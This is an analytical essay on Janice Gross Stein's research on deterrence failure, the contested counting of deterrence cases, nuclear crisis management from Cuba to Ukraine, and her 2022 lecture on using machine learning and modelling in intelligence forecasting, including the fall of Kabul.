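# Janice Gross Stein's psychology of deterrence and artificial intelligence

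## Why deterrent threats fail, 1985 to 1990

Janice Gross Stein, born in 1943, is a Canadian political scientist at the University of Toronto, where she founded the Munk School of Global Affairs. She specializes in the Middle East, negotiation and how leaders make foreign policy. In the 1980s, she and the American political scientists Robert Jervis and Richard Ned Lebow argued that deterrence often fails because leaders misread threats, their adversaries and themselves. That work was about human decision-makers, and her remarks on artificial intelligence came decades later.

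Deterrence means trying to stop an adversary from acting by threatening consequences that outweigh the gains. Lebow and Stein (1990) write in *Deterrence* that the defender must define the behaviour it will not accept, publicise its commitment to punish or restrain anyone who crosses the line, show resolve, and have the means to carry out the threat. Compellence uses threats to make an adversary do something or undo what it has already done. The economist Thomas Schelling gave both their classic treatment in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Davis (2024), in *Article Review 167*, summarises the rational half of that book as arguing that war comes about when the target of a threat does not believe it, or believes it but thinks the punishment too small to cancel the gains. If that is right, a defender whose threat is failing should make it clearer or bigger.

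To see how the model works, suppose a leader values a piece of territory at 100 and puts the loss from a war over it at 200. If p is the probability that the defender will fight, attacking is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 200 × p. Staying put is worth zero, so the leader should attack only if p is below one third. If the true probability is one half, attacking is worth −50, and a well-informed leader stays put. A leader who believes that p is 0.2 values the attack at +40 and goes ahead, even though the threat and the defender's resolve are the same. A bigger threat can still fail. Doubling the loss from war to 400 only makes the mistaken leader indifferent, and if the leader's estimate of p also slips to 0.1, the attack again seems worthwhile, at +50.

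### Two ways of getting the number wrong

*Psychology and Deterrence*, the 1985 book by Jervis, Lebow and Stein, is largely about where such mistaken numbers come from. They did not dispute the arithmetic, but they objected that deterrence theorists had taken the inputs for granted, as though a challenger's estimate of p would match the defender's real intentions if the defender signalled them well enough. In the historical cases they studied, misperception (a gap between what leaders believe about an adversary or situation and what is true) was common and followed patterns.

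One pattern is unmotivated bias, which is error that comes from the ordinary shortcuts of thinking rather than from a wish to believe something. Suppose a government has concluded that its rival is bluffing, and the rival then issues a warning. Warnings are nearly always ambiguous, because a state that means to fight and a state that hopes to avoid fighting will both talk tough. The government therefore reads the warning as more bluffing, and it grows more confident because the rival has behaved as expected. The defender, which issued the warning, makes a matching error. It knows its own intentions, so its signals seem clear to it, and it seldom checks how they look to the other government.

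Motivated bias comes from need or fear. A leader faces a problem at home or abroad that only a challenge to the adversary seems likely to solve. Giving up the challenge would mean living with the problem, which is painful to contemplate, so the leader starts to treat the challenge as feasible because it has to be. The leader gradually lowers estimates of the adversary's resolve, stops listening to advisers who bring bad news, and largely ignores warnings that the policy will end in disaster. In his chapter on the Falklands war of 1982, Lebow finds this wishful thinking in London as well as Buenos Aires.

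A stronger threat may correct neither unmotivated nor motivated bias. A leader with an unmotivated bias interprets the new threat through the same beliefs that distorted the last one, though sufficiently blunt evidence can correct the error because the leader has no emotional stake in it. Motivated bias is harder to correct because it does not come from a lack of information. If the leader is driven more by fear of loss than by hope of gain, a stronger threat also adds to the pressure that made the challenge look necessary, and deterrence can then help to bring on the attack it was meant to prevent.

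The two biases are much easier to separate in theory than in historical records, because an ignored warning looks the same whichever bias produced it. Critics of the psychological school quickly raised a third possibility, that the leader understood the odds and accepted the risk.

### Cairo

In her two chapters in the book, Stein looks at a single conflict from both sides. In the war of June 1967, Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria, and the Suez Canal had become the front line. "The View from Cairo" examines five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egyptian leaders seriously considered using force to change this.

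In the spring of 1969 President Gamal Abdel Nasser began a war of attrition, with sustained shelling of Israeli positions along the Suez Canal. Egypt's leaders knew that Israel had the better air force, but also that Egypt had more guns along the canal and that Israel, with its small population, was sensitive to casualties. They believed that Israel would limit its response to the canal zone, partly because the United States would restrain it. Instead, Israel brought in its air force that summer and in January 1970 began bombing targets deep inside Egypt, some of them near Cairo. Nasser had to ask Moscow for air-defence crews. Within a year, the Egyptians had faced both vertical escalation (a rise in the intensity of a conflict) and horizontal escalation (its spread to new places or parties).

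Nasser and his generals never doubted that Israel would fight back, so the Israeli threat was credible in the classical sense, but they misjudged how far Israel would go. Stein traced this error to a habit she found in all five decisions. Egyptian leaders thought hard about their own purposes, needs and constraints, but hardly at all about how the situation looked to Israelis, who found a slow loss of soldiers on the canal intolerable. In one of the book's best examples of motivated bias, they assigned a low probability to an outcome that would have wrecked their plan, with little basis besides their need for the plan.

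The October 1973 war is harder to classify. Anwar Sadat, who succeeded Nasser in 1970, proclaimed 1971 the "year of decision" but did not attack that year, because his forces could not counter Israeli air power. Deterrence was working so far, but the occupation continued, the economy was suffering, students and officers were restless, and détente between Washington and Moscow threatened to freeze the territorial status quo. In late 1972 Sadat told his commanders to plan a limited war with the weapons they had. They would cross the canal, take a narrow strip of the east bank under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and hold it long enough to force the great powers to act, while Syria attacked on the Golan.

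Sadat knew that Egypt was the weaker side and expected Israel to fight. He was mostly right about the military balance, and his planners designed the operation around Israel's advantage. The Egyptians did badly once they departed from that design. They lost a large part of their armour when they advanced beyond their missile cover on 14 October. Israeli troops then crossed the canal and cut off an Egyptian army in the last days of the war, which ended in a superpower alert. Even so, Sadat got the diplomacy he wanted and eventually regained the Sinai.

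This was not necessarily a misperception. The calculation above set the value of staying put at zero. If a leader finds the status quo unbearable and that value is −60, an attack worth −50 becomes the better choice even when p is estimated correctly. Stein stressed that Egyptian leaders came to see inaction as worse than war, which explains why Israel's military superiority did not deter them. It is less clear that this explanation requires psychology, since a rational-choice theorist can also use the value of −60. The 1969 decision supports the claim about bias much better than the 1973 decision does. The sources also need some care, because much of the evidence about Egyptian deliberations comes from speeches, memoirs and interviews, and participants who describe a decision after a war have reasons to make it sound inevitable.

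### Jerusalem

Where 1973 does show plain misperception is on the defender's side, which is the subject of "The View from Jerusalem".

Israeli military intelligence knew that Egypt's commanders had long regarded an attack as hopeless until they had aircraft or missiles that could strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. From these two facts, analysts concluded that neither country would attack until Egypt had such a long-range strike force. Israelis later called this rule "the conception." By the first days of October, military intelligence also knew that both armies were massing at the front, but analysts interpreted the deployments according to the rule. They took the Egyptian deployment for an annual exercise and attributed the Syrian one to nervousness after an air battle on 13 September, in which Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft.

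The rule had once been accurate, but Sadat dropped the requirement when he ordered a limited war, because a crossing protected by air-defense missiles did not need it. Israeli analysts went on treating a condition that Egyptian officers had set for one kind of war as a condition for any war. This reasoning rested on a broader inference from capability to intention, that Sadat would not attack because Egypt would lose and he knew it. Egypt would indeed have lost, and Sadat did know it, but the conclusion follows only if he found the status quo tolerable. Israeli leaders had not examined whether he did, since they had studied the military balance closely but given little attention to the balance of need.

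Most of this looks like unmotivated bias, with each new sign fitted to an existing belief. Experience had reinforced that belief. In the spring of 1973 Egypt made threatening preparations and Israel carried out an expensive partial mobilisation, but no attack came, and the intelligence officers who had predicted this gained authority. Israeli leaders also had motives for holding the belief. Calling up the reserves was costly, an election was due at the end of October, and it was comfortable to think the existing lines were safe. They were also afraid of frightening Damascus and Cairo into war, and on 5 October Prime Minister Golda Meir asked Washington to pass on an assurance that Israel had no plans to attack, a step the field calls reassurance. This was a sensible way to deal with an adversary acting out of fear, but Egypt and Syria were by then carrying out a plan, and they attacked the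 following afternoon.

Together, the chapters describe an Israeli threat that Egypt's leaders received, believed and worked around. Israel's leaders inferred from the threat's strength that it must be deterring Egypt. The record does not settle whether a full Israeli mobilisation in the last week of September would have made Sadat hesitate once more.

### The argument over cases

In an exchange in *World Politics* in January 1989, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected that a few case studies of failure do not show that deterrence usually fails. Successful deterrence tends to produce no crisis and no memoirs, so a scholar looking for cases will mostly find failures. If threats kept the peace in ninety of a hundred rivalries, a study of the other ten might find misjudgement in every one. That would not show that misjudgement caused the failures, because leaders in the ninety peaceful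 rivalries may have misjudged just as often. Achen and Snidal added that rational deterrence theory is about choices and makes no claim about how leaders think, so evidence of muddled thinking does not by itself count against it.

In their reply in the same issue, "Rational Deterrence Theory: I Think, Therefore I Deter", Lebow and Stein argued that if a theory names the conditions under which threats should work, cases in which those conditions held and the threat still failed are a fair test of it. They also thought the theory's elegance depended on assumptions that few real leaders meet, such as freedom from domestic constraints and an ability to tell correctly who is the challenger and who the defender. Their defense of selecting failed cases is only partly convincing. Such cases can refute the claim that credible threats always succeed, which hardly anyone makes, but testing whether they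 usually succeed requires a success rate. Stein's Cairo chapter is less open to this objection than most because it includes years when Egypt held back as well as years when it attacked, but it covers only one country in one conflict.

Statistical researchers calculated how often deterrence succeeded. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Huth and Russett tested an expected-utility model on 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to protect another. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Neither a formal alliance nor the overall strategic balance made a systematic difference. In a later version of the data, threats succeeded in 34 of 58 cases, almost 60 percent.

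In 1990 Lebow and Stein went back over these cases one at a time. They coded all of them and had students do the same independently, then met to resolve the differences. By the count in Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, they examined 67 cases from the two versions of the data and discarded 53. Ten qualified as real deterrence encounters, with at most two successes among them. (The totals in the various accounts do not quite line up, probably in part because Lebow and Stein coded three compound episodes twice.)

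| | Cases accepted | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Huth and Russett | 58 | 34 |
| Lebow and Stein | 10 | 2 at most |

Lebow and Stein used the same definition of deterrence as Huth and Russett. A case counts if a challenger is considering an attack on a country and a third state commits itself to that country's defence, and it is a success if the challenger holds off because of the threat. The two pairs disagreed about what evidence shows that a challenger meant to attack. In 1946, for instance, the Soviet Union pressed Turkey over the Black Sea straits. Lebow and Stein cite histories that describe the pressure as purely diplomatic and report that the Turks understood it that way, which would mean there was no attack to deter. They reclassified eight other cases as compellence, including Austria-Hungary's success in forcing Serbia out of northern Albania in 1913 and America's failure to make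 North Vietnam stop supporting the Viet Cong in 1964 and 1965. Scholars also disagreed about outcomes. An earlier study by Alexander George and Richard Smoke classified the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a failure of American deterrence, while Huth and Russett classified it as a success.

In their 1990 reply, which Fearon quotes, Huth and Russett conceded that intent was an important problem. Their own test was behavioural. It required that someone in the challenger's leadership be recommending or considering force, and that this be visible in statements or troop movements. Lebow and Stein called such signs unreliable, since states move troops for many reasons, and wanted documents and several streams of evidence read in context. Huth and Russett answered that this left too much to the reader's judgement. They said good practice called for explicit rules, fixed without regard to how each case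 turned out, and that Lebow and Stein had not written any. They also challenged the one robust success left on Lebow and Stein's list, the American warning that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Washington had threatened to suspend economic aid rather than to use force, so the case did not meet the agreed definition. Huth and Russett reported that a simple rational model still predicted respectably after they had granted several of the coding complaints.

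The statisticians and the historians each had a point, and Fearon attributes their disagreement to how challengers choose which defenders to test, rather than to temperament. He distinguishes general deterrence, in which the standing balance of power keeps a rival from starting a challenge, from immediate deterrence, in which a challenge is already under way and the defender tries to stop it going further. An opportunist will test a defender who looks irresolute, and will back off if that defender unexpectedly mobilises. Only a challenger who wants the prize badly enough to risk war will test a defender who looks certain to fight, and repeating the threat will not deter that challenger. In a collection of crises, then, the most credible threats should fail most often, even if every leader involved is perfectly rational.

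Lebow and Stein excluded many cases because the threats in them were not credible signs of what either side intended. By Fearon's argument, this filter alone would raise the failure rate among the remaining cases. Lebow and Stein's ten cases therefore cannot show that psychological bias explains the failures, because calculating leaders would have produced much the same list. Huth and Russett's 58 cases do not support the classical theory either, since the relationships that hold for general deterrence may reverse once a crisis has begun. Stein's evidence about particular decisions, such as what Nasser assumed about Israeli bombing in 1969, is unaffected because it does not depend on these data sets. But the count of cases no longer supports the view that such errors are the usual reason threats fail.

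Later work also found a problem with the statistics. In *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) point out that standard regression models do not reflect how each side acts on its expectations of the other, and that using them on such data has the same effect as leaving out a relevant variable. They turned Huth and Russett's reasoning into a formal model and used that model as the statistical test. This is a better test, but it still covers only immediate deterrence on behalf of a third party. Nobody in the dispute had produced a figure for how often a standing threat keeps a rival from starting a crisis at all.

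## How nuclear crises were contained, from Cuba to Ukraine

After the dispute over counting cases, Lebow and Stein concentrated on two crises in which they could find out what leaders on both sides had been thinking. *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) covers the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the US-Soviet confrontation at the end of the October 1973 war. The title responds to American claims of victory in the Cold War, which Pelopidas, in *We all lost the Cuban missile crisis* (2015), considers the book's main target.

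*Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein 1995), an article drawn from the book, distinguishes the reality of nuclear deterrence from the strategy. The reality was that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both countries. Leaders on both sides knew this, and it made them cautious. The strategy was the attempt to use that danger for political ends, through arms build-ups, missile deployments, alerts and boasts of superiority. Lebow and Stein argue that the reality helped pull leaders back from the brink of war, but that the strategy had helped bring them there and prolonged the Cold War.

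Lebow and Stein worked from newly declassified documents and interviews with Soviet and American policy-makers, some speaking on the record for the first time. This was far better evidence than earlier scholars had, but memories of nuclear crises are unreliable. Harry Truman claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, yet no historian has found a record of the nuclear threat he supposedly used. Retired Soviet officials may have been no more accurate, and around 1990 they had reasons to describe Soviet policy as defensive.

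### Cuba, October 1962

By this account, the two governments' threats against each other led to the missile crisis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of a nuclear superiority he did not have. President John F. Kennedy responded by speeding up the American missile programme, his officials announced that the United States was in fact far ahead, and American Jupiter missiles were installed in Turkey. Kennedy considered all this prudent. Khrushchev saw a growing danger to the Soviet Union and to Cuba, and he secretly sent missiles to the island. Kennedy explicitly warned against doing so, believing that Khrushchev had no such plan, but Khrushchev had already made the decision. The warning did not prevent the deployment, and it made the missiles much harder for Kennedy to tolerate once American intelligence had found them.

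Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October and kept the news secret for six days. Many of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the sites. With time to argue, they moved towards a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev some days to decide how to respond. By Saturday 27 October little time remained. The missile sites were close to ready, a Soviet crew had shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot, and Khrushchev had increased his demands. His letter of the day before had implied that a promise not to invade Cuba would be enough, but now he also wanted the American Jupiter missiles removed from Turkey.

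That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to meet alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, Robert Kennedy offered a promise not to invade Cuba and said that the missiles in Turkey were not an insurmountable difficulty either. He said the president would need four or five months to remove these Jupiter missiles and could not discuss this publicly, because an open trade would damage NATO. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer the next day, and called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". On Sunday Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

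The American public did not learn of the trade for decades. In his posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy appears to refuse any exchange. Theodore Sorensen, the speechwriter who edited the book, admitted in Moscow in 1989 that he had cut the deal out of the diary. The National Security Archive prints his admission beside Dobrynin's cable. Strategists who knew only the public terms could easily conclude that firmness alone had worked.

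The Kennedys' offer was a form of reassurance, which means reducing an adversary's fear or need to act, through restraint, promises or limits that it can observe. Kennedy's officials thought they gave up almost nothing by promising not to invade Cuba, because they had no plan to invade. Khrushchev was convinced that they did have one, so he saw the promise as a large concession.

Robert Kennedy also told Dobrynin that if American planes bombed the sites, the Soviet Union would "undoubtedly" hit back somewhere in Europe. Lebow and Stein find this a strange thing to say while making a threat, since it emphasizes how dangerous the threat would be to carry out. They conclude that he was asking for help in avoiding a war. That is plausible, but he also spoke of generals who were "itching for a fight" and of events slipping out of control. Dobrynin could have heard that as a plea or as a very frightening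 threat. Khrushchev's memoirs even describe Robert Kennedy as worried about a military coup.

### The alert of October 1973

The second crisis began when a ceasefire failed. The United States and the Soviet Union had arranged one for 22 October, but Israeli troops kept advancing and trapped Egypt's Third Army. Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, a collection of declassified documents, writes that Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had virtually given Israel permission to violate the ceasefire. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Richard Nixon proposing that the two powers send forces together, and said that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to consider acting alone.

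Kissinger and his colleagues took the second part as the real message. Nixon had gone to bed, and his chief of staff would not wake him. Senior officials met without him at 10.40 p.m. and within an hour had put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness. They wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert quickly and Moscow to drop any plan to intervene. Lebow and Stein add that the officials did not fully understand what the alert meant in practice and were sure it carried no risk.

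Soviet intelligence noticed the alert. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo meeting that followed, described it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* (1993). Brezhnev was indignant and puzzled. He thought his letter had been mainly about joint action, and could not see what the alert had to do with it. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted to answer mobilisation with mobilisation. The defence minister proposed calling up 50,000 to 70,000 men and occupying the Golan Heights. The prime minister and the foreign minister refused to consider sending troops. Brezhnev then asked whether they might simply not respond. He said Nixon was too nervous and they should let him cool down. Most of the others welcomed the idea.

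Lebow and Stein conclude that the alert angered and humiliated Brezhnev but deterred nothing, because he had already decided against sending troops. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study released by the U.S. Department of Defense, also dismisses the American signal as useless. Israelyan's account largely supports this, though it gives less weight to fear of war. He says the Soviets responded calmly mainly because their military had not prepared for any intervention. Brezhnev was also about to address a peace congress with more than 3,000 delegates.

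Soviet policy was also less passive than the phrase "no intention" suggests. The historian Sergey Radchenko found that Brezhnev asked the Politburo to consider stationing warships off Tel Aviv or letting Egypt fire Soviet-supplied rockets deep into Israel, according to a Daily Alert digest of his article. Radchenko judged Soviet policy to be bad crisis management rather than a plot against American influence, according to the summary in Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon*.

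Brezhnev could wait without much risk, and that probably did more than the alert to end the danger. If he had taken Andropov's advice and mobilised Soviet forces, American officials would have felt sure they had interpreted his letter correctly.

### Did the threats work?

One objection is that threats did restrain both sides. Khrushchev removed his missiles while the American navy surrounded Cuba and an invasion force gathered. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that Kennedy could stand firm because he knew the United States had nuclear superiority. Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022) notes that two major crisis datasets record the 1962 crisis as an American victory, though historians have long thought the outcome less clear.

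Lebow and Stein accept that fear of war restrained everyone involved, but dispute that superiority or displays of resolve gave Washington the advantage. In 1962 the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use against the Soviet Union, which could use at most 350 against the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, remembered an estimate that perhaps thirty Soviet warheads would get through, and said that no president would accept even that. If a ten-to-one lead had been decisive, Kennedy would not have needed to give up the Jupiter missiles. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), a study of Kennedy's taped meetings, also finds that the Soviet ability to retaliate strongly influenced what his advisers were willing to do.

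Lebow and Stein also compared Soviet behaviour with the nuclear balance from 1947 to 1985, asking scholars and former officials to rank Soviet challenges by seriousness. Moscow was most assertive in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and again around 1959 to 1962, when the United States was far ahead. A smaller peak came between 1979 and 1982, when the two sides were roughly equal. This pattern counts against the view that nuclear superiority restrains a rival. But three peaks are a small sample, and the early ones came while the status of Berlin and Korea was still unsettled, which might explain them regardless of the nuclear balance. Lebow and Stein argue that the long peace held partly because neither superpower was ever unhappy enough with the status quo to want a war.

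Their distinction between reality and strategy is harder to maintain inside a crisis. Khrushchev feared war in late October 1962 partly because Kennedy had blockaded Cuba, and the blockade was itself a threat, an attempt at compellence. There is strong evidence that Kennedy's concessions mattered but much weaker evidence that his threats were unnecessary, since Khrushchev gave no sign of removing the missiles before Kennedy made his threats. Luck may also deserve some of the credit. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of recent histories, describes a trend towards seeing the crisis as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe.

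### Ukraine and "learning by doing"

American deterrence failed in 2022, when Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine even though U.S. officials had warned him of severe consequences and offered to discuss Russia's security concerns. In *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, Stein (2023) asks how the United States then armed Ukraine without setting off a war between Russia and NATO.

Stein begins by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and has the data to estimate their probabilities, as an insurer does. Under uncertainty, the data are missing. Under radical uncertainty, the decision-maker knows neither the consequences of the options nor their probabilities. Nuclear escalation is radically uncertain because there have been far too few wars involving nuclear powers to calculate how often they escalate. Stein writes that people dislike uncertainty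 and turn it into risk by making up a number. In her work of the 1980s, the problem was that leaders misjudged an adversary's resolve. This problem is deeper because there may be no correct estimate for leaders to make.

Schelling had seen a use for this uncertainty. A government cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it, but it can credibly do something that might get out of hand. In a 1959 memo for the RAND Corporation he called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threat works because the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. Suppose each day of a crisis carries a 2 percent chance of a war that nobody chooses. After ten days the chance that war has broken out is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, and the more frightened side will want to settle first. Schelling described this as manipulating risk, but Stein prefers to call it manipulating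 uncertainty, because in a real crisis nobody knows how likely war is.

By Schelling's standard, Putin's threats were weak. He announced a "special regime of combat duty", which turned out to mean extra staff at command centres, and hinted at nuclear retaliation against anyone who interfered. But he did not give up any control or take any nuclear weapons out of storage. Stein thinks the threats still slowed and limited American aid. She acknowledges that this is an inference, based partly on conversations with officials, because nobody can know what Washington would have sent without the threats.

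Leaders may also not know their own preferences until they act. Stein draws here on the psychologist Daryl Bem, who argued that people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. If Bem is right, there may be no answer yet to what Putin would do if his army collapsed, and spying on him would not reveal one.

President Joe Biden's response was to set limits and then take small steps inside them. He said publicly that:

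- the United States did not want a war between NATO and Russia;
- American forces would not fight unless Russia attacked the United States or its allies;
- Washington would not try to remove Putin;
- it would not encourage or enable Ukraine to strike beyond its borders;
- any Russian use of nuclear weapons would bring severe consequences.

The first four are reassurance, and the last is deterrence. The administration then sent portable anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, waited for Moscow's reaction, and sent longer-range rocket artillery when Moscow responded only with words. Armoured vehicles, Patriot air defences and tanks followed over the next year, and in May 2023 Biden agreed to F-16 training for Ukrainian pilots. Stein calls this method "learning by doing", in which the government takes a small step, waits for the adversary's response, and adjusts before taking the next one.

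Critics said that Ukraine lost ground and lives because of the pauses, and that Putin would never have used a nuclear weapon because it would have ruined his relations with China and India. Stein answers that nobody has enough access to Putin to be that confident. Many analysts had also called an invasion irrational in January 2022. This is a good argument against certainty, but it does not show that the pace was right. Stein writes that she cannot confidently conclude that American strategy prevented escalation, because there is no direct evidence of Russian intentions.

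Stein names four challenges to future success. A government that takes small steps may cross a threshold without knowing it, especially if earlier successes have made it overconfident. Going slowly also continues to harm Ukraine. Russian leaders who believed they were facing defeat might take risks they had so far refused, because people tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. And the poor performance of Russia's conventional forces could lead Moscow to rely more on nuclear weapons, after a decade in which its doctrine had moved toward relying on them less.

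Davis admired the article but was puzzled that the pauses would matter. If Putin revised his beliefs as a rational calculator would, it should hardly matter whether he learned of American support in instalments or all at once. Davis explains the effect with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Given time, they get used to a small loss and measure the next one from their new position. Suppose a leader retaliates whenever a loss feels larger than 5, and each arms delivery is a loss of 2. Five deliveries at once feel like 10, so he retaliates. If they are far enough apart, each feels like 2, and he never does. If they come too quickly for him to adjust, the losses add up, and he retaliates after the third, when the total reaches 6.

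In Stein's account, a government pauses between steps to learn how its adversary is reacting, so it could move on as soon as its intelligence services reported no reaction. It would have to wait longer if, as in Davis's account, the pause is meant to give the adversary time to adjust. Davis also doubted that any American president could offer much reassurance to a defeated Russia, for domestic reasons. He wondered what a skilled practitioner of nuclear threats might achieve if half-hearted ones had made Washington this careful.

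Since Davis's review of February 2024, the war has gone well past its original limits. In May 2024 Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American weapons at some targets inside Russia, and in August Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region. In November Biden let Ukraine use longer-range American missiles against Russian territory. Putin approved a nuclear doctrine that lowered the stated threshold for nuclear use, much as Stein had feared, and fired a new intermediate-range missile without a nuclear warhead at the city of Dnipro. The war also spread to a new party when North Korean soldiers fought for Russia in Kursk. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit Russian strategic bombers at their bases. Stein had placed attacks on nuclear forces at the outer limit of what Russia would tolerate, but Russia replied with conventional strikes.

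Russia had still not used a nuclear weapon by the end of 2025. Critics of restraint can take this as proof that the early limits were pointless. Davis's reasoning would equally predict this if Putin had spent three years getting used to each step. The two explanations are very hard to separate without a war in which the West sent everything at once.

### What restraint needs

In Stein's account, restraint depends first on leaders having time to wait, but waiting tires them. On 29 October 1973, four days after the Politburo had chosen not to answer the American alert, Andropov (1973), in *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov*, told Brezhnev that Washington and Israel were drawing out the ceasefire talks partly to exhaust the Soviet leadership. He wrote that American assurances came each morning, and that each afternoon a desperate appeal from Sadat kept Brezhnev working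 until the next day. Andropov may have been wrong about the motive, but he described a leader who was losing the ability to think carefully, and he recommended a slower pace.

The adversary must also be able to understand the signals. In October 2022, with Russian troops retreating, American intelligence learned that Russian commanders had discussed when they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, and Moscow accused Ukraine of preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb". The top American and Russian generals, Mark Milley and Valery Gerasimov, talked by telephone about the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine. Stein thinks this lowered the tension because it gave both men the same text to discuss. International inspectors then visited Ukraine and found no dirty bomb. An unexplained worldwide alert, like the one in 1973, is much harder for the other side to interpret.

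Finally, leaders have to be able to revise their beliefs. Stein first developed the idea of learning by doing in a 1994 article on Mikhail Gorbachev. He came to power with few fixed views on security, and he had a strong motive to find better ones because he wanted to reform the Soviet Union at home. Most leaders are more committed to their views, and people draw different lessons from the same crisis. After the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev each believed that the other also dreaded war, and within a year they had signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Many officials in both governments decided instead that the stronger side had won, and pressed for more missiles.

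## What Stein has said about AI in foreign policy and war

By 2022 Stein was asking whether machines could correct some of the errors she had spent decades finding in leaders and their advisers. Her fullest answer is a lecture called "AI, machine learning, and foreign policy", part of the *Artificial Intelligence Is Here Series* (2022) from the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal civil servants. The school published the recording on 6 September 2022, but the event took place in April. In the live discussion after the lecture, which Stein had recorded beforehand, the political scientist Jon Lindsay invited viewers to an event in Toronto that Friday, 22 April. The lecture's main case is the fall of Kabul in August 2021, and Stein doesn't mention the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The event took place seven months before ChatGPT was released, and Stein mostly used "AI" to mean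 software that finds patterns in large collections of data.

### Intelligence as prediction

Stein begins by calling intelligence estimates predictions about what people, or a virus, will do. She says people save effort with mental shortcuts and often see the patterns they expect, so their errors are systematic rather than random. This describes unmotivated bias, though Stein does not use the term. She credits the finding to research on human decision-making and does not mention deterrence or her own books.

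Stein offers two remedies. The first is machine learning, which suits problems with plenty of data. Developers train a system on one set of cases, validate it on a second, and test it on new ones to measure its error rate. The second is modelling, which suits rare, complex events. Analysts write down their assumptions, check them against the past, and then vary them to see how the forecast changes.

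Stein lists six uses for AI and says she could name hundreds. It could search intercepted voice communications for patterns that help predict what adversaries will do, and map hidden networks from records of who talks to whom. It could also trace criminal money, track migration by satellite, detect disease outbreaks from web searches and warn of breaks in supply chains. She says the web-search method is known to have worked, but the best-known attempt, Google's flu tracker, gave roughly double the official American figures in the winter of 2012–13, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. Of the six uses, the analysis of voice communications is closest to the problem in Stein's earlier work of how to tell what a hostile government intends.

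Stein's main worry is the data, because the people who build a data set put their own biases into it, through what they leave out as well as what they include. Her example is American software that predicts which offenders will commit another crime. Journalists had found it to be biased against Black people. An analyst who does not know the limits of the data will be overconfident and pass that overconfidence on to ministers. But Stein adds that unaided human judgement is biased too, and that its errors are harder to see and correct. She wants officials to ask whether a machine does better than the people it would assist, since neither will be perfect.

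That test is sensible, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. In the live discussion, Stein said that human error causes more than 97 percent of plane crashes. The usual estimates are nearer 70 to 80 percent, and they don't count the crashes that pilots prevented. Lindsay immediately mentioned the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Achen and Snidal had made a similar complaint about the study of deterrence, that it overlooked the cases where deterrence worked.

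### Kabul

Before the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, one large US intelligence agency predicted that President Ashraf Ghani's government would last at least two years without American troops, and another predicted at least one. In early August 2021 the agencies revised their forecasts and said the government could collapse by the end of the year. President Biden, believing he had several months, agreed to Ghani's request not to start an evacuation that would undermine confidence in the government. Kabul fell on 15 August, and Canada left behind hundreds or perhaps thousands of Afghans who had worked for it.

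Stein does not think machine learning could have predicted the date Kabul fell, because it is harder to forecast when something will happen than whether it will, and there were few past cases to learn from. She would instead have used a model for which officials agreed in advance what factors would drive a Taliban victory and what to watch for. They would then have updated it every hour with the position of Taliban forces, the state of the roads, the deployment of Afghan special forces and the speed of the advance. Stein says that two northern provinces fell without a fight on 5 August, and that she then concluded Kabul would soon follow. She argues that if governments had read the signs the same way, they could have had aircraft in Kabul a week before the Taliban took the city.

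The telling sign is much easier to pick in hindsight. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August and the first in the north a day later, so governments would have had to react almost at once to gain the week Stein describes. Her safeguard is to argue about the indicators beforehand. Israeli intelligence had something like this before October 1973, in "the conception", and was misled by it. Stein also recommends running several models with different assumptions, which would probably have helped more in 1973. She does not make the comparison with 1973 herself.

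Stein asks whether Canadian analysts did better than American ones, since Canada had withdrawn its forces in 2014 and its analysts had less reason to be optimistic. They did no better. This is the closest the lecture comes to discussing motivated bias, but the comparison is a poor test of it because, as Stein says, Canada got much of its intelligence from the United States.

In her account of Kabul, Stein assumes that predictions almost always drive decisions. With motivated bias, decisions drive predictions, and a better forecast does little to help the leader. The moderator, Martin Green, who was responsible for intelligence assessment in Canada's Privy Council Office, gave a milder example from his own experience. Early in 2022, his analysts told him that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and he could not believe that Putin would do it.

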